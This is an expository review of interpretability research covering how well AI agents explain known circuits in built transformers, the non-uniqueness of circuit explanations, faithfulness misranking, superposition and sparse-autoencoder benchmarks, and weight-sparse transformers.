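| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The three proprietary models rarely made claims that their observations didn't support. Each had 16 fully supported hypotheses and one partly supported one. Qwen had only seven fully supported hypotheses. It tended to start from a valid but general observation and then add details without evidence.

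In one case, the network detects spam keywords such as "offer" and "free". The agent observed that a small group of neurons in the MLP was strongly active at every position, then hypothesised that the MLP detects spam patterns specific to certain positions by gathering information from earlier tokens. Nothing in the observation suggested this. An MLP also can't gather information from other positions by itself, so the agent could have rejected the claim without an experiment.

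A hypothesis that follows from the observations can still be wrong, so the agent must next plan a test of it. Even the best models had trouble with this step. A sound plan tests a prediction implied by the hypothesis but not by its closest rivals, as in HyVE's patching experiment on the frac_prevs MLP.

For the averaging head in the same network, one agent planned a weaker test. It hypothesized that the head reads the marks at earlier positions and writes the running fraction. To test this, it proposed replacing the head's output with its average on sequences with different fractions of x's, and checking whether the damage varied with the fraction. This would show that the network needs the head to compute the fraction. But the result would probably look much the same if the head attended mainly to the x's, which is the mistake in the description that earned 1 point. Comparing the head's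 attention to x's with its attention to other tokens would better distinguish the two possibilities.

Ablation is particularly uninformative in this benchmark. The agent already knows from HyVE's instructions that every listed component is causally relevant to the task, so an experiment that only shows a drop in performance when a component is missing tells it nothing new. In the spam case, the agent planned to patch the MLP at the positions of spam words, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. That experiment could not have shown whether the MLP gathers information from earlier tokens.

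The ratings of plans are less reliable than the ratings of descriptions. The two students' kappa was only 0.37, which suggests that people differ considerably on what makes a test adequate. Khan and colleagues therefore keep this measure out of the official scores. But the two language-model judges ranked the models in the same order when rating plans for the whole benchmark, with GPT-5.4 first at 1.85 and Qwen last at 0.76. The gaps at the top and bottom are probably real, but the order of Claude and Gemini is less certain.

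### Good plans and broken code

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but its explanations were the worst among the three proprietary models, probably because nearly half of its programs failed. Claude's plans were weaker, but 93% of its programs ran.

Many of the failures across all four models were ordinary programming errors. The agents mixed up array shapes or called the helper functions incorrectly. Sometimes they forgot to store their output in the variable that HyVE requires. They also forgot to allow for the beginning-of-sequence token, and so worked on the wrong position.

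Even a high success rate calls for some caution, because it counts every program that runs. A program that patches the wrong token, as in this last mistake, may still run and produce a number that the agent treats as evidence.

About half of GPT-5.4's attempts fail, and the failures probably come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands a helper function is likely to misuse it again. If the failures were independent, all five attempts that HyVE allows would fail only about 3% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). Khan and colleagues suggest simpler and more restrictive helper functions, which would probably help GPT-5.4 most, since it already designs good experiments.

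The researchers also counted how many components each model resolved by finding support for one of its three hypotheses. Models that resolved more components tended to give better explanations. Claude resolved the most, and Qwen left many unresolved. GPT-5.4 resolved the fewest of the three proprietary models, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its broken code.

Its better plans may also have contributed. A demanding test refutes more hypotheses than a lenient one, and HyVE's agents have to count a hypothesis as refuted whenever the result is ambiguous. An agent that runs lenient tests will find support for most of its hypotheses, including the wrong ones. The share of resolved components is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own, because an agent could raise it by making its tests easier.

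Claude's weaker plans seem to have done little harm. Perhaps a first guess about a circuit this small is often roughly right, so a lenient test doesn't matter. Weak tests would matter more in a circuit where the obvious first guess is wrong, because an agent that had done well on AgenticInterpBench might accept that guess.

### Does the fixed loop help?

HyVE requires its agents to observe before they hypothesise and to run at least one intervention before they accept a hypothesis. Claude Code, a general programming agent, has no such requirement, and comparing the two suggests that the requirement affects how an agent works. Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 of 31 cases. In the other 16, it based its explanations on the examples and its observations, without checking that the components had the effects it ascribed to them.

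An explanation that an agent has not tested may well be correct, since examples and observations can reveal much about a circuit with one or two components. A score for the final answer would not show whether the agent tested its explanation, and tested and untested explanations can read exactly the same. Anyone who wants to rely on an agent's explanation of a network without an answer key therefore needs to check the record of its experiments.

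The loop is also cheap to run. Running it on all 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini, or between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit. Qwen took about ten hours on a graphics processor. At these prices, the limits of three hypotheses and five attempts could be raised, at least for circuits the agent fails to resolve. But more hypotheses would help only if the tests could separate good ones from bad ones.

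### Newer models

Khan and colleagues published their results in June 2026, and there appear to be no AgenticInterpBench scores for models released since. Newer models would probably make fewer programming errors, which might be enough to raise the score of a model with GPT-5.4's pattern of strengths. It is harder to guess whether they would also design better tests.

The available work on newer models and agents does not measure how well they explain known circuits. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that do research with sparse autoencoders. In the Anthropic test described earlier, done with Claude Opus 4.8, tools for reading activations did not help agents predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. That test involved no known circuits, and the tools could not change activations, so it is weak evidence about how well a newer model would do in HyVE's loop,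 where the agent can intervene on the component it is trying to explain.

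## Does a known circuit have only one correct explanation?

Khan and colleagues' answer key has one description for each component, and an agent gets full marks only if the judges decide that its description matches. This scoring is fair if the way a network was built leaves only one correct explanation of it. Construction rules out many explanations but usually leaves more than one.

### Two programs for the same fraction

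A network can compute frac_prevs, the running fraction of x's, by averaging or by counting. The averaging program, which Lindner and colleagues compiled, marks the x's in the variable `is_x` and averages the marks over the positions so far. The counting program has different intermediate steps:

```
x_prevs = select(tokens, "x", ==) and select(indices, indices, <=)
n_x = selector_width(x_prevs)
frac_prevs = n_x / (indices + 1)
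```

In the counting program, each position counts the x's up to and including itself, then divides by the number of tokens so far. On the input c, x, a, the averaging program stores the marks 0, 1, 0, while the counting program stores the counts 0, 1, 1. Both output 0, 1/2, 1/3, and their outputs also match on every other input.

To tell them apart, an agent has to intervene on the stored variable (`is_x` or `n_x`). Suppose it replaces that variable with its value on c, c, a:

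| Positions replaced | Averaging program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
| All | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Second only | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3 |

Replacing the variable everywhere makes both programs give the answer for c, c, a. Replacing it only at the second position makes their outputs differ. In the averaging program, the third position reads the mark at the second, so the output at the third position changes as well. In the counting program, a count affects only the output at its own position.

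SIIT, the training method behind InterpBench, swaps a component's whole output, so its swaps inside the circuit would not separate marks from counts. The strictness loss separates them, because a first-layer MLP can write a count only if an attention head has already gathered information from earlier positions. Patching that head would then change the answer, which the strictness loss penalises.

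Other pairs of programs are harder to separate. This one marks every token except x, averages those marks and subtracts the result from 1:

```
not_x = (tokens != "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = 1 - aggregate(prevs, not_x)
```

Since `not_x` is always 1 minus `is_x`, swapping either variable between two inputs has the same effect, whichever positions the agent chooses. Setting the variable to 0 distinguishes the programs, because the averaging program then outputs 0 everywhere and the `not_x` program outputs 1. This test would work in a compiled network, where one dimension holds the number itself. But in a semi-synthetic network, the vectors that represent the two values are learned in training, and neither is labeled 0. HyVE found that the MLP's vector for x was far from its vectors for the other tokens. This fits "the MLP marks the x's" and "the MLP marks everything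 except x" equally well, so a judge should accept both.

### Explanations at different levels of detail

People can agree on a network's variables and still describe it in different, correct ways. One person might say that a frac_prevs network outputs the running fraction of x's. Another might say that an MLP marks the x's and a head averages the marks, and a third might list the neurons that respond to x and the directions they write to. An answer key based on a RASP program describes the network line by line because its makers specified the network that way.

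Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit that gives nearly the same outputs on a task. By this definition, a single step from input to output is an interpretation, and so is the circuit itself, though not a useful one. The same circuit therefore has different interpretations at different levels of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

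Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing networks. Suppose we want to know whether two networks use the same algorithm. We first make a variant of one of them by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Then we check whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of representations are close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error. We repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn, and compute

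congruity = 1 − |2w − 1|

where w is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer. If the networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If the variant is always closer, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on their six programs for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. From each program they produced 100 networks with different architectures and weights, using Gupta and colleagues' technique for training a known circuit into a network. Every network was at least 96% accurate. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that find duplicates by counting.

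Some of the sorting programs put the numbers in ascending order and others in descending order. "It sorts the list and checks the result" describes them all, but a more detailed explanation would distinguish them. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail, and an intermediate score reflects this better than a yes or no.

The method also gave sensible results on language models. On indirect object identification, average congruity was high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families (0.73 for one and 0.92 for the other) but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. This is weaker evidence than the permutation test, since those findings could be wrong.

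Congruity shows whether two networks share an interpretation, but not what that interpretation is. It might still help grade agents. One could write an agent's explanation as a RASP program, train networks from it, and measure their congruity with the network the agent examined. An explanation would then not be marked down for different wording, provided it led to the same program.

### Do experiments single out one explanation?

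An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that explanations are often not identifiable. As Sun and Toneva summarise the result, one algorithm can fit many circuits, and one circuit can fit many algorithms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews this problem and reports that exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random. Many incompatible circuits remained after researchers kept only the faithful circuits with no unnecessary parts.

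The paper illustrates the difficulty with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Replacing only one of the nodes with 0 leaves the output equal to X, so the circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all have perfect faithfulness. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, and no general preference for simplicity can break it because the two nodes are interchangeable.

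A different experiment can distinguish these explanations. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, so only "A and B" still fits. Adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but can never enlarge it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

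SIIT removes this type of ambiguity. If the program gave the job to A alone, replacing B's value with its value from another input would sometimes change the answer, and the strictness loss would train that effect away. Ordinary training doesn't penalize such effects. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a study of small networks trained on Boolean tasks, found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with a unique circuit. Small networks with strictly enforced circuits are therefore probably less ambiguous than the networks people most want to explain.

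Another source of ambiguity is how researchers translate a network's activations into a program's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be any function, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough translation can recover the input and compute the algorithm itself. In one experiment, such translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification in untrained language models with random weights.

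Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching a network to an algorithm means little without an assumption about how networks encode information, for example that they encode it linearly. InterpBench largely avoids this problem because Gupta and colleagues assigned each variable to the whole output of a chosen component before training, so nobody can adjust the match afterwards. The problem remains for an agent that looks for a variable in some direction inside a component's output.

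Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. Their paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well-defined. Both claims could be true even if several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that people who believe every network has one true algorithm still need evidence to identify it.

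An investigator's choices can also determine the explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small thousands of times, varying settings such as the search method, the ablation and the score, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of these searches, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and a fixed rule turned each result into a short claim about which layers perform the task and how large the circuit is.

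Two randomly chosen settings led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it came from late ones. Differences in circuit size explained some of this variation, but the layers named still differed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits. Mahale also found that these circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the searches picked up real information. The study covers one task in one model. Nobody can say for certain which claim about GPT-2 is right, but on a built network one could at least see which settings recover the known circuit.

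### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers with several candidate circuits often choose the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this is a reliable way to choose. They measured faithfulness as

F(S) = −E[KL(p_M ‖ p_S)]

where p_M is the full model's probability distribution over answers and p_S is the distribution from circuit S when everything outside it is replaced. The average E is over 100 inputs. KL is the KL divergence, so F is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The replacement can be an activation from another input (resampling), an average or zero.

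They then measured held-out behaviour on 100 other inputs:

Q(S) = the share of answers on which circuit S agrees with the full model

For one task, Q is instead the share of answers that are correct. Q always uses resampling, regardless of which replacement F uses. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the table gives the probability of the first. For simplicity, F and Q use the same two inputs:

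| | Input 1 | Input 2 | F | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Circuit B | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.113 | 100% |
| Circuit W | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.010 | 50% |

W matches the model's probabilities much more closely, but its small error on the second input flips the answer. Someone who cares about probabilities could reasonably prefer W, so a misranking is not always a mistake. Its seriousness depends on how much of the model's behaviour one loses by choosing according to the score.

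Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known, and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models. They replaced some of the parts in each circuit, from a single part to three quarters of them, with parts from outside it. The circuits in each pair were the same size, so neither could rank higher just by including more of the network. No search method had produced these circuits, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation.

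This table shows the range across tasks for pairs of edited circuits. The loss is the difference in Q within misranked pairs, in percentage points:

| Replacement used for F | InterpBench pairs misranked | Median loss | Language-model pairs misranked | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7–16.3% | 0.5 | 4.4–7.8% | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.1–21.6% | 1.5 | 6.2–24.7% | 3.0 |
| Zero | 8.4–70.2% | 13.7 | 18.6–53.4% | 14.1 |

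With resampling, most misrankings are minor. The median loss is 0.5 points, which means the chosen circuit gets about one more answer in 200 wrong. But in 1,138 of the 4,787 misranked InterpBench pairs, the loss was at least five points.

Zero ablation is much worse. In InterpBench networks, this may be partly because SIIT allows constant outputs outside the circuit. But the problem isn't confined to built networks, since zero ablation also misranked more than half the pairs on one GPT-2 task.

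Misranking also occurs among circuits that search methods find. Geng and colleagues ran four methods on the same tasks and compared equal-sized circuits found by the same method. With resampling, the share of misranked pairs on the language-model tasks was 13.2% for subnetwork probing on connections, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. The average losses were about one to two points. On InterpBench, the shares ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, and the losses were smaller.

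Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works, and one circuit may perform better under the new conditions than another for reasons unrelated to how well it reproduces the model.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the search methods' results that were misranked on both sets of inputs, each with a loss of at least half a point. They then restored the original signals on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher, trying up to 50 selections of connections per pair. For 96 of the pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of inputs.

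Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough in 72 pairs on the inputs used for the search. Because so many selections were tried, some could have worked on those inputs by luck, and 12 of the 72 failed on new inputs. In the other 60 pairs, the restored groups were typically the 17 connections into a single component. These cases are good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the misranking. But Geng and colleagues caution that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself, so the method can help diagnose a misranking but does not provide a better score.

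The results also depend on Q, which too replaces everything outside the circuit, so context distortion can affect it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without recovering its mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly calls matching outputs a "crude surrogate" for matching the algorithm.

In the InterpBench results, the known circuits agreed with the full networks on 97.3% to 100% of answers, but EAP-IG's circuits of the same size did at least as well on average in all ten networks. One reason may be that Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the known circuits, which in one network increased the number of connections from the 30 listed to 587. An EAP-IG circuit of that size can include the important connections and many others that happen to help.

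Geng and colleagues use Q to decide which circuit is better, even when one of the two is the known circuit. Under zero ablation, they counted faithfulness as misranking 44.7% of comparisons between EAP-IG's circuits and the known ones. Since EAP-IG's circuits usually had the higher Q, the known circuit probably had the higher faithfulness in many of these comparisons. If the known circuit is taken as the correct answer, faithfulness rather than Q ranked those pairs correctly.

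### What can an answer key settle?

An answer key can settle a disagreement like this one because it doesn't rely on either score. It lists the circuit's components and the variable each one's output encodes. If an agent claims that the MLP in a frac_prevs network detects the letter "a", the claim is wrong, and swapping the MLP's output between inputs will show the error.

The answer key is less reliable about how a component produces its output. Khan and colleagues' judges took a point off a description that said the averaging head attends mainly to the x's, because the program attends equally to all positions so far. But SIIT tests only the head's output. Training didn't directly require equal attention, though it is the obvious way to compute the fraction. One would have to look at the trained head's attention weights to be sure the description was wrong.

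The key also doesn't determine which wording or level of detail is right. A judge could allow for different wordings by checking whether the agent's description and the official one predict the same results for every swap. "Marks everything except x" would then get full credit. The judge has to specify the level of detail in the question, because an agent can't tell from the network whether the judge wants one sentence about the algorithm or an account of the neurons.

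The network compiled from the program that checks whether a number is prime looks up stored answers. In a semi-synthetic network trained from the same program, the explanations "it looks up the answer" and "it searches for divisors" predict the same result for every swap of the MLP's output. An agent would have to study the neurons to choose between them, and the answer key could not confirm its choice.

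## What changes when a network packs many features into few dimensions?

The InterpBench networks have few variables and plenty of dimensions to represent them. Language models probably have more features relative to their dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. An investigator who changes one direction and assumes that everything else stays the same can then be wrong, because the change can also affect other features.

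### Three features in a plane

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network for studying this. The network squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how active each feature is, and each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the directions can all be at right angles if the network represents no more than m features, but they have to overlap if it represents more.

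Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, b is 0, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction then reads 1 on itself and −1/2 on either of the others. The network recovers the following:

| Active features | h | Readings on 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
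| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because ReLU removes the two false readings. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error is

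3p²(1 − p) × 1/2 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always output 0 for feature 3, which gives an expected error of p. The overlapping arrangement has a much lower error when p is 0.1 (0.0165 against 0.1) but a slightly higher one when p is 0.5 (0.56 against 0.5). Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active. Most features of text are probably like this; for example, few sentences mention arachnids.

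The triangle is only an illustration. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that superposition itself probably carries over to real networks, but calls its results about geometry "much more uncertain".

### What an ablation removes

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a task depends on feature 1. It might ablate the feature's direction by subtracting whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w₁)w₁

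In the plane, this sets the first coordinate to 0. The outputs change as follows:

| Active features | Output before | Output after ablating direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Ablating feature 1's direction weakens feature 2 when only feature 2 is active, strengthens feature 2 when features 1 and 2 are both active, and erases features 2 and 3 when those two are active. If the task were to detect features 2 and 3 together, the ablation would make the network fail, and an agent that assumed one variable per direction would wrongly conclude that the task uses feature 1.

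This can't happen in a network compiled by Tracr, which reserves separate dimensions for every variable. There, h · w₁ is exactly the value of feature 1, and subtracting it doesn't change the other variables. An agent could therefore do well on compiled networks by using an experiment that gives false results in networks where features share dimensions.

A better experiment would apply ReLU to the reading first and subtract only what remains, which would leave h unchanged whenever feature 1 is absent. Another would patch in the whole vector from a different input, as HyVE did with the MLP in frac_prevs. If the two inputs differ only in feature 1, the patch changes h by exactly w₁, and the overlap doesn't affect the result. But to write such a pair of inputs, the agent must already understand the feature fairly well.

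### Compressing a compiled transformer

To study superposition in a network whose algorithm they knew, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual streams of some compiled transformers. They used a single matrix W to translate every component's output into a smaller stream, and its transpose to translate the stream back whenever a component read from it. They kept all the original weights fixed and trained only W, with the loss

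L = L_out + L_layer

L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

L_out measures errors in the final answer. L_layer compares each layer's output in the original network, hᵢ, with its output in the compressed network, ĥᵢ. This term is meant to make the compressed network compute its answers the same way as the original.

Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream of the frac_prevs network from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of accuracy. They knew what every original dimension meant, so they could also see what the compression had done. With 8 dimensions, the token x, the marks and the output mostly kept separate dimensions. The network discarded the identities of the other tokens, which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. Only one position can be current at a time, and the toy model predicts that features that never occur together will share space.

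The marks and the token x also shared part of their space, since both record whether the token is an x. The toy features in the plane are independent, so they could not overlap for this reason. In a network that runs an algorithm, later variables depend on earlier ones, so two directions may overlap because they carry the same information.

Compression had a different effect on the sorting program, which finds each number's place by counting the smaller ones. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network (1 would mean the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's place. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed network seems to store it as a number along a single dimension.

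The compressed network therefore produced correct outputs through a somewhat different computation, although L_layer penalised departures from the original. How much this matters depends on how detailed an explanation is meant to be. "It counts the smaller numbers and moves each number to its place" still appears to describe both networks. But an agent that correctly reported a numerical encoding would contradict Tracr's labels, and Lindner and colleagues accept that the labels are no longer an exact ground truth after compression.

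### Several circuits in one network

Giving a network more tasks can also make it more crowded. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Evan describes training several known circuits into one transformer, using a modified version of SIIT, InterpBench's training method. Evan worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the makers of InterpBench.

The aim was to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is only one possible cause of such neurons. Two features at right angles don't overlap, but if both lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron still responds to both features.

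Evan designed circuits by hand for four tasks:

- deciding whether brackets balance
- deciding whether a string has more opening than closing brackets
- removing consecutive duplicates
- removing every token that has appeared before

A token at the start of the input specifies which task the combined network should do, and one attention head reads it. Each circuit has its own heads, but the circuits share MLPs.

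Swapping activations between tasks could leave the program with no correct answer. For example, the letter c has no meaning in a bracket task. Evan solved this by replacing each foreign token with a random one from the current task's vocabulary.

The networks were trained to give the right answer under every swap, but this doesn't show that any neuron is polysemantic, because an MLP with enough neurons could use a separate group of them for each task. Evan could have forced the tasks to share neurons, but wanted polysemanticity to arise naturally and "didn't have the chance to test" whether it had. Evan also planned to train sparse autoencoders on the networks next, but ran out of time.

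The post also points out that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features at that step, the autoencoder might be at fault, or training might not have put those features in the network. The answer key could not distinguish these explanations because, as in InterpBench, it does not record which directions encode a variable.

### Thousands of known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this difficulty by leaving out the network. They generate vectors that resemble a language model's activations directly from features they have specified:

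a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each c is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at a time on average. Most of the features belong to hierarchies in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and features such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together.

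A feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15 on average, compared with 1/2 in the plane. But many features are active at once, and their overlaps combine. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, so 33 other active features would disturb a reading of one feature by roughly 0.036 × √33 ≈ 0.2, a fifth of that feature's own strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

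The benchmark tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which try to recover the features from the activations alone:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line converts an activation into a list of latents. Either the function σ or a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from the latents. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and researchers hope each latent will then represent one feature.

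Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well it detected that feature. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Its training requires small groups of latents to rebuild the activation alone, which encourages them to learn general concepts first. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained most of the information needed to detect those features.

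Matching Pursuit, the type that rebuilt activations best, was poor at finding features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its match with the true features got worse. In the example of three features in the plane, h is (−1, 0) when features 2 and 3 are both active. A single latent pointing that way would rebuild h perfectly, although no feature points there. Latents can therefore reconstruct activations well without matching the true features, much as a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the right one.

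Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the poor results of SAEs on language models can't be excused by the common suggestion that the models' features may not be directions at all, because SAEs also fall short here, where the features are directions by construction. One could object that 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately. They reply that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well, so a good method should be able to cope.

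The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including Matryoshka's combination of good features and poor reconstruction. But its features have no meaning and no later computation uses them, so an agent could find a feature's direction but would have nothing to explain about what the feature represents or does.

### An agent that improves the method

Agents have worked on SynthSAEBench, but to build better SAEs. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly choose an idea, implement it, train an SAE and write a report. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional human suggestions. The average match between the latents' directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin found that even a decoder trained on the true feature activations reached an average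 match of only about 0.87 with 4,096 latents.

Claude's most original change came from a 2010 paper on an older technique. The SAE makes a first estimate of the latents, subtracts the activation they would produce, reads the latents again from the remainder, and adds 0.3 times this second reading to the estimate. This partly undoes the interference between features. When features 1 and 2 are active in the plane, the first readings are 1/2 each and the readings of the remainder are 1/4 each, so the correction raises both estimates to 0.575, closer to their true value of 1. More than three rounds of correction improved reconstruction but made the features worse, as with Matching Pursuit.

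These gains may not carry over to language models. Chanin reports that the correction "seems to break" on language models at the strength that worked best on the benchmark, and suspects that Claude fitted its methods too closely to a single synthetic dataset. Bussmann reports that another group of Claude agents reached 0.989 on the same task by discarding latents whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. That method has not been tested on language models.

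Claude also misread its own experiments at times. In one case, a bug kept its code from testing an idea at all, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea did not work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. An agent explaining a circuit could make the same error, and there would be no benchmark score to expose it.

### Networks with few connections

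Researchers can also try to train networks with less overlap from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

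For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need, replacing each part's output with an average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing the circuits and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the tasks.

One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, the first MLP writes one signal that is positive for either type of mark and a second that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the model's choice.

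Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, much as frac_prevs averages its marks. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is strong evidence for an explanation because it concerns inputs that nobody used to find the circuit.

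But nobody specified these circuits in advance, so the answer key is a human analysis that took about a day per circuit. Some parts that had a clear meaning within a task also responded to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in sparse models have a clear explanation, unlike those in ordinary models, but that one weight can take part in several circuits. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models.

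### What an agent found in a sparse network

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) applied an agent called InterpAgent to one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models. One part of InterpAgent searches for neurons that are more active on one group of prompts than on others. Another part proposes a hypothesis about what a neuron responds to, writes prompts that should and should not activate the neuron, and revises the hypothesis if the results contradict it.

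The researchers supplied 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax, such as import statements and comments. The search found neurons that marked each kind. These included two of the four neurons that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list from the human analysis of the quotation circuit, one for double quotation marks and one for single quotation marks.

The two it missed were the signal for a mark of either type and the signal that distinguishes single from double marks. A search for differences between the types would overlook the first. The search also covered only neurons inside the MLP, while Gao and colleagues' diagram shows both signals in the residual stream, where the MLP writes its results. The score of two out of four may therefore understate how well the search did.

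The agent then explained 14 neurons. On average, its hypotheses correctly predicted 75% of the time whether a neuron would respond to a new prompt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that accuracy was above the 50% expected by chance for 12 of the 14 neurons. The accuracies they list are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests about 16 prompts per neuron. Random guessing on 16 prompts would score above 50% about 40% of the time, so the weaker results among the 12 are not very informative.

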